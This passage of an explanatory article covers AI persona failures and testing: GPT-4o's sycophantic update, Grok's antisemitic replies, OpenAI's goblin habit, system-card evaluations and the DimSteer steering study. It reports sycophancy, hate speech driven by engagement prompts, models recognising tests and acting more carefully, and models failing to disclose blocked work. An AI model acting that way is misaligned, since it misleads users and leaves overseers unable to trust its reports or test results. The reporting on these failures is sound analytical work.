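
A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user feedback scores the honest reply 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. The honest reply scores higher overall (0.74 to 0.58) if feedback makes up 20% of the total reward, but the flattering reply scores higher (0.70 to 0.65) if feedback makes up half.

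Another weakness of thumbs ratings is that the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply. According to the newsletter Interconnects, this probably leads to sycophancy. For example, someone who has just described a business plan may well prefer to hear that it is brilliant.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of users given the new version with those of users who still had the old one. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

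The A/B test could hardly have caught the problem. OpenAI's measures in such tests include thumbs ratings, which the training had just rewarded. A model that had learned to win approval would therefore score well even if its advice had become worse. Grading a text with the verifier that guided its generation is the same mistake. The other measures, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, also reflect what users like.

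The test is therefore some evidence that people prefer agreeable replies, at least at first, though OpenAI published no figures. It provides no evidence about how such replies affect people's judgement. To study that, researchers need to measure something other than approval, such as whether people still hold a false belief after the conversation. A more pleasant model can also be less accurate, as in the experiments on warmth training.

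OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and early usage had made the problem clear. That night the company edited the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when other metrics look good.

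OpenAI called its explanation of the cause an early assessment. The same update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and Interconnects reports that the system prompt changed too. Each training change had looked beneficial on its own, so the failure may have come from their combination, which separate tests of each change cannot detect.

### Grok's instructions in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update late on the evening of 7 July had accidentally brought back old instructions. The update stayed live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

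xAI says that it noticed the replies that morning and searched for the cause with ablations, which are experiments that remove parts of a system to find out which ones matter. It blamed three instructions:

- one described Grok as blunt and unafraid to offend people who are politically correct;
- one told it to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its reply;
- one told it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging.

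Grok's intended persona was blunt, lively and responsive. According to xAI, the instructions led Grok to favor engagement over its core values and to repeat views from earlier posts in a thread, including hate speech.

An instruction to reflect the user's tone is harmless when the user is friendly, so a developer who tested it only on ordinary posts would probably find that it worked. Tests need to include hostile posts as well as friendly ones. They also need to include whole threads, because Grok was also copying what earlier users had written.

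Ablations are better evidence of a cause than a comparison of Grok before and after the update, because they can isolate a single instruction. However, xAI published its conclusions without the results. It blamed instructions, but in a 12 July post that Maginative reproduces, Musk blamed "garbage" in the underlying model and said that several hours of work on the system prompt had not solved Grok's swings between political extremes. Both explanations can be true, since an instruction can bring out something that a model has already learned.

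xAI removed the old instructions and published the new system prompt. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the revised prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims, provided that empirical evidence supported them. It also told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media and X are biased.

Publishing a prompt lets outsiders find some problems. In February 2025, X users noticed a line in Grok's prompt telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI removed the line after they pointed it out. But a prompt is only part of what controls a persona, and The Decoder notes that xAI disclosed little about Grok's training data or alignment methods.

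### How a "Nerdy" personality spread goblins

A persona setting in ChatGPT had a much more harmless side effect, which OpenAI traced in more detail. The system prompt for the setting, called Nerdy, described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". OpenAI also trained its models with a reward that encouraged this personality. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the reward led the models to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

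The first clear sign came in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since GPT-5.1's launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%. OpenAI didn't find this alarming until a larger increase followed with GPT-5.4.

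That increase revealed the source of the goblins. Nerdy replies made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. On average, they mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often as other replies did.

The playful system prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI compared outputs for the same tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", and found that the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets it examined. During training, mentions of creatures increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. Although the reward applied only to Nerdy replies, it changed weights that the model uses for every reply.

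Reusing outputs probably strengthened the habit. Developers often use a model's own replies for supervised fine-tuning, so a rewarded habit can enter the next model's training data. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI has stronger evidence for this explanation than for its account of the GPT-4o update, because it could compare replies to the same task and count a distinctive word. Training one model with the Nerdy reward and another without it would be a better test, but OpenAI reports no such experiment. A more serious trait, such as condescension, might spread in the same way, and counting words would not help much to detect it.

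OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. When employees tried that model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, they immediately noticed its references to goblins.

The company therefore added an instruction to Codex. In the wording Nerdbot reproduces, the model must never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless this is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. A token mask could not apply this exception, which matters because a programmer may be writing a fantasy game.

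An instruction can allow exceptions for relevant mentions, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will comply. PC Gamer mentions a user who said the creatures kept appearing after an update meant to curb them. The instruction also left the learned habit in place, and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the ban for users who want to "let the creatures run free".

### Behaviour documents and personality settings

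OpenAI starts from its Model Spec, a published document on how its models should behave, and uses the document's principles to train models and judge new versions. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the April 2025 update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. A written standard helps everyone recognise a failure, but developers still need training that produces the desired behaviour and tests that detect its absence.

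Users can adjust ChatGPT's default style by describing the replies they want in custom instructions. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI also promised a choice of several default personalities, arguing that no single default could suit 500 million weekly users from every culture. Letting users choose makes sense for warmth and tone, which they can usually judge best, but it is less suitable for honesty, because a user who chooses a supportive personality has not necessarily asked for false reassurance.

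The goblin case shows that training a model for one personality option can change the others, so a company should test the default personality again after training an optional one.

Developers who build on a model also depend on its default style, which can change with each release. *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* (Southern, 2026) reports that the model writes more concisely by default and that OpenAI suggests revisiting old prompts that ask for concise replies. Because "be concise" sets no target length, a prompt that once produced answers of a suitable length could now make them too short.

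### What companies measure before release

AI companies publish many of their test results in system cards, which are reports that accompany new models. The contents of two recent ones, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), give an idea of which attributes the company tests:

| Attribute | Tests in the system cards |
|---|---|
| Safe replies | Challenging prompts, users under 18, and jailbreaks (attempts to get around safety training), including some over several turns |
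| Health advice | HealthBench, and mental health conversations with simulated users who make the task difficult |
| Factual accuracy | Hallucinations, including cases that users had flagged |
| Honesty with users | Deception about coding work, and behaviour when a search tool is broken |
| Respect for limits | Obeying restrictions and warnings |

Most of these attributes concern safety and honesty. The GPT-6 Astra card's chapters on safety, health, hallucination and alignment have no headings for sycophancy, warmth or personality. OpenAI may test these three as part of other evaluations or without publishing the results, so the headings don't show whether it kept its 2025 promise to measure sycophancy before each release.

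In a note added to the GPT-6 Astra card on 9 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. One reason is that a model may recognise a test and behave more carefully, which would make the measured failure rate lower than the rate in ordinary use. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did.

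Using tasks from real work should reduce this problem, because they are closer to what the product will do than invented test questions are. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 tasks from its employees' use of Codex, and the model received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as the company's Sol model. The result depends on the monitor that raises the flags, and employees of an AI company may not use a coding agent the way other customers do.

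A specific test can reveal a problem that general ones miss. The "Blocker Deception" section of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers whether a model discloses that something blocked its work. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file. A user who receives a report that looks finished may not realise that the model never read one of the documents.

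OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that instructions added to Codex substantially reduced these omissions. Adding them was quicker than retraining the models, just as editing the system prompt was the quickest response to GPT-4o's sycophancy. But the instructions apply only in Codex, so developers who use the same models in other products should test whether the models report obstacles, and may need to write their own instructions.

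### Writers and automatically discovered sliders

*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) tested how well people can control a model themselves, something product incidents reveal little about. The 16 participants already used AI for writing at least a few times a week. The system's sliders let them adjust style without describing every change in words.

DimSteer finds the controls by looking at how a model's own replies to a prompt differ:

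1. Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about four billion weights, writes 30 replies to the prompt.
2. The software averages the activations at layer 21 over each reply, which gives 30 lists of numbers.
3. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the three directions along which these lists vary most.
4. A second language model reads the replies at either end of each direction and names the difference, for example "Formality" or "Urgency". The software removes sliders with near-duplicate names.

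Moving a slider steers the activations h while the model writes a new version:

h ← h + ‖h‖ (α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + α₃v₃)

Here each v is one of the directions, scaled to a length of 1, each α is a slider's position between −1.5 and 1.5, and ‖h‖ is the length of the activations. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5, so moving the slider for the direction (1, 0) to 0.2 adds (1, 0) and gives (4, 4). Multiplying by ‖h‖ keeps the change proportional to the length of the activations.

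In an earlier evaluation of the discovery method, eight people requested 245 style changes across 20 prompts. About 73% of the directions the method found matched a request, but the directions covered only about 44% of the requests. DimSteer therefore also lets writers name their own attribute and builds a contrastive steering vector for it.

The participants revised five texts with the sliders and the same five by prompting alone. Four of the texts were set tasks, such as a description of a night market and an urgent message to colleagues, and each participant supplied the fifth. Half the participants started with the sliders and half with prompting, so practice could not systematically favour one interface. Both interfaces used the same model. The table gives the average time and median ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

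| Measure | Prompting | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5 | 2 |
| Effort | 6 | 2 |
| Frustration | 5 | 2 |
| Perceived success | 6 | 6 |
| Time per task | 5.72 minutes | 3.22 minutes |

All 16 participants found the sliders less mentally demanding and less frustrating, and finished their tasks faster with them. These are large effects for such a small group. However, participants could tell which interface was new, which may have influenced their ratings. They also judged their own success, and no independent readers compared the finished texts. The study therefore supports claims about effort but not about the quality of the writing.

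Participants also said the sliders gave them ideas for changes they would not have thought of. All 16 agreed that the controls were for things they wanted to adjust, and 15 said they would not have asked for the same changes in a prompt. One participant, who wanted a storm to feel more uncomfortable, found a slider called "Dissonance" and liked it, though they had not had a word for the effect.

The ratings may exaggerate how new these ideas were. Before seeing the sliders, participants wrote down what they wanted to change, and some described the same ideas in other words. One asked for "more seriousness" and then recognised it in "Formality". Comparing all the written intentions with the sliders would measure discovery better than asking people afterwards what they would have thought of on their own.

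The sliders also had side effects. When asked whether a slider changed only what its label described, participants gave a median rating of 4.5, not reliably above the neutral rating of 4. Thirteen participants used a view that highlighted the differences between versions, and five created their own control.

Mallavarapu and Gu compared the sliders only with prompting, so the time saved could come from having any sliders at all rather than from discovering them automatically. In a small additional test, eight other people compared the names of the discovered sliders with names suggested by GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial chatbot, and preferred the discovered set in 21 of 32 choices. They saw only the names, so their choices are only weak evidence of which sliders would work better.

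Although the sliders took less effort, participants split eight to eight on whether they would use sliders or prompting for their own writing. Nine felt more in control with the sliders and seven with prompting. Those who preferred prompting valued the freedom to explain exactly what they wanted, and several participants asked for both. DimSteer allows both, but the researchers had told participants to rely on the sliders to measure the sliders' effect. The tasks lasted only a few minutes, so the study can't show whether people would keep using the sliders for months or whether their writing would improve.
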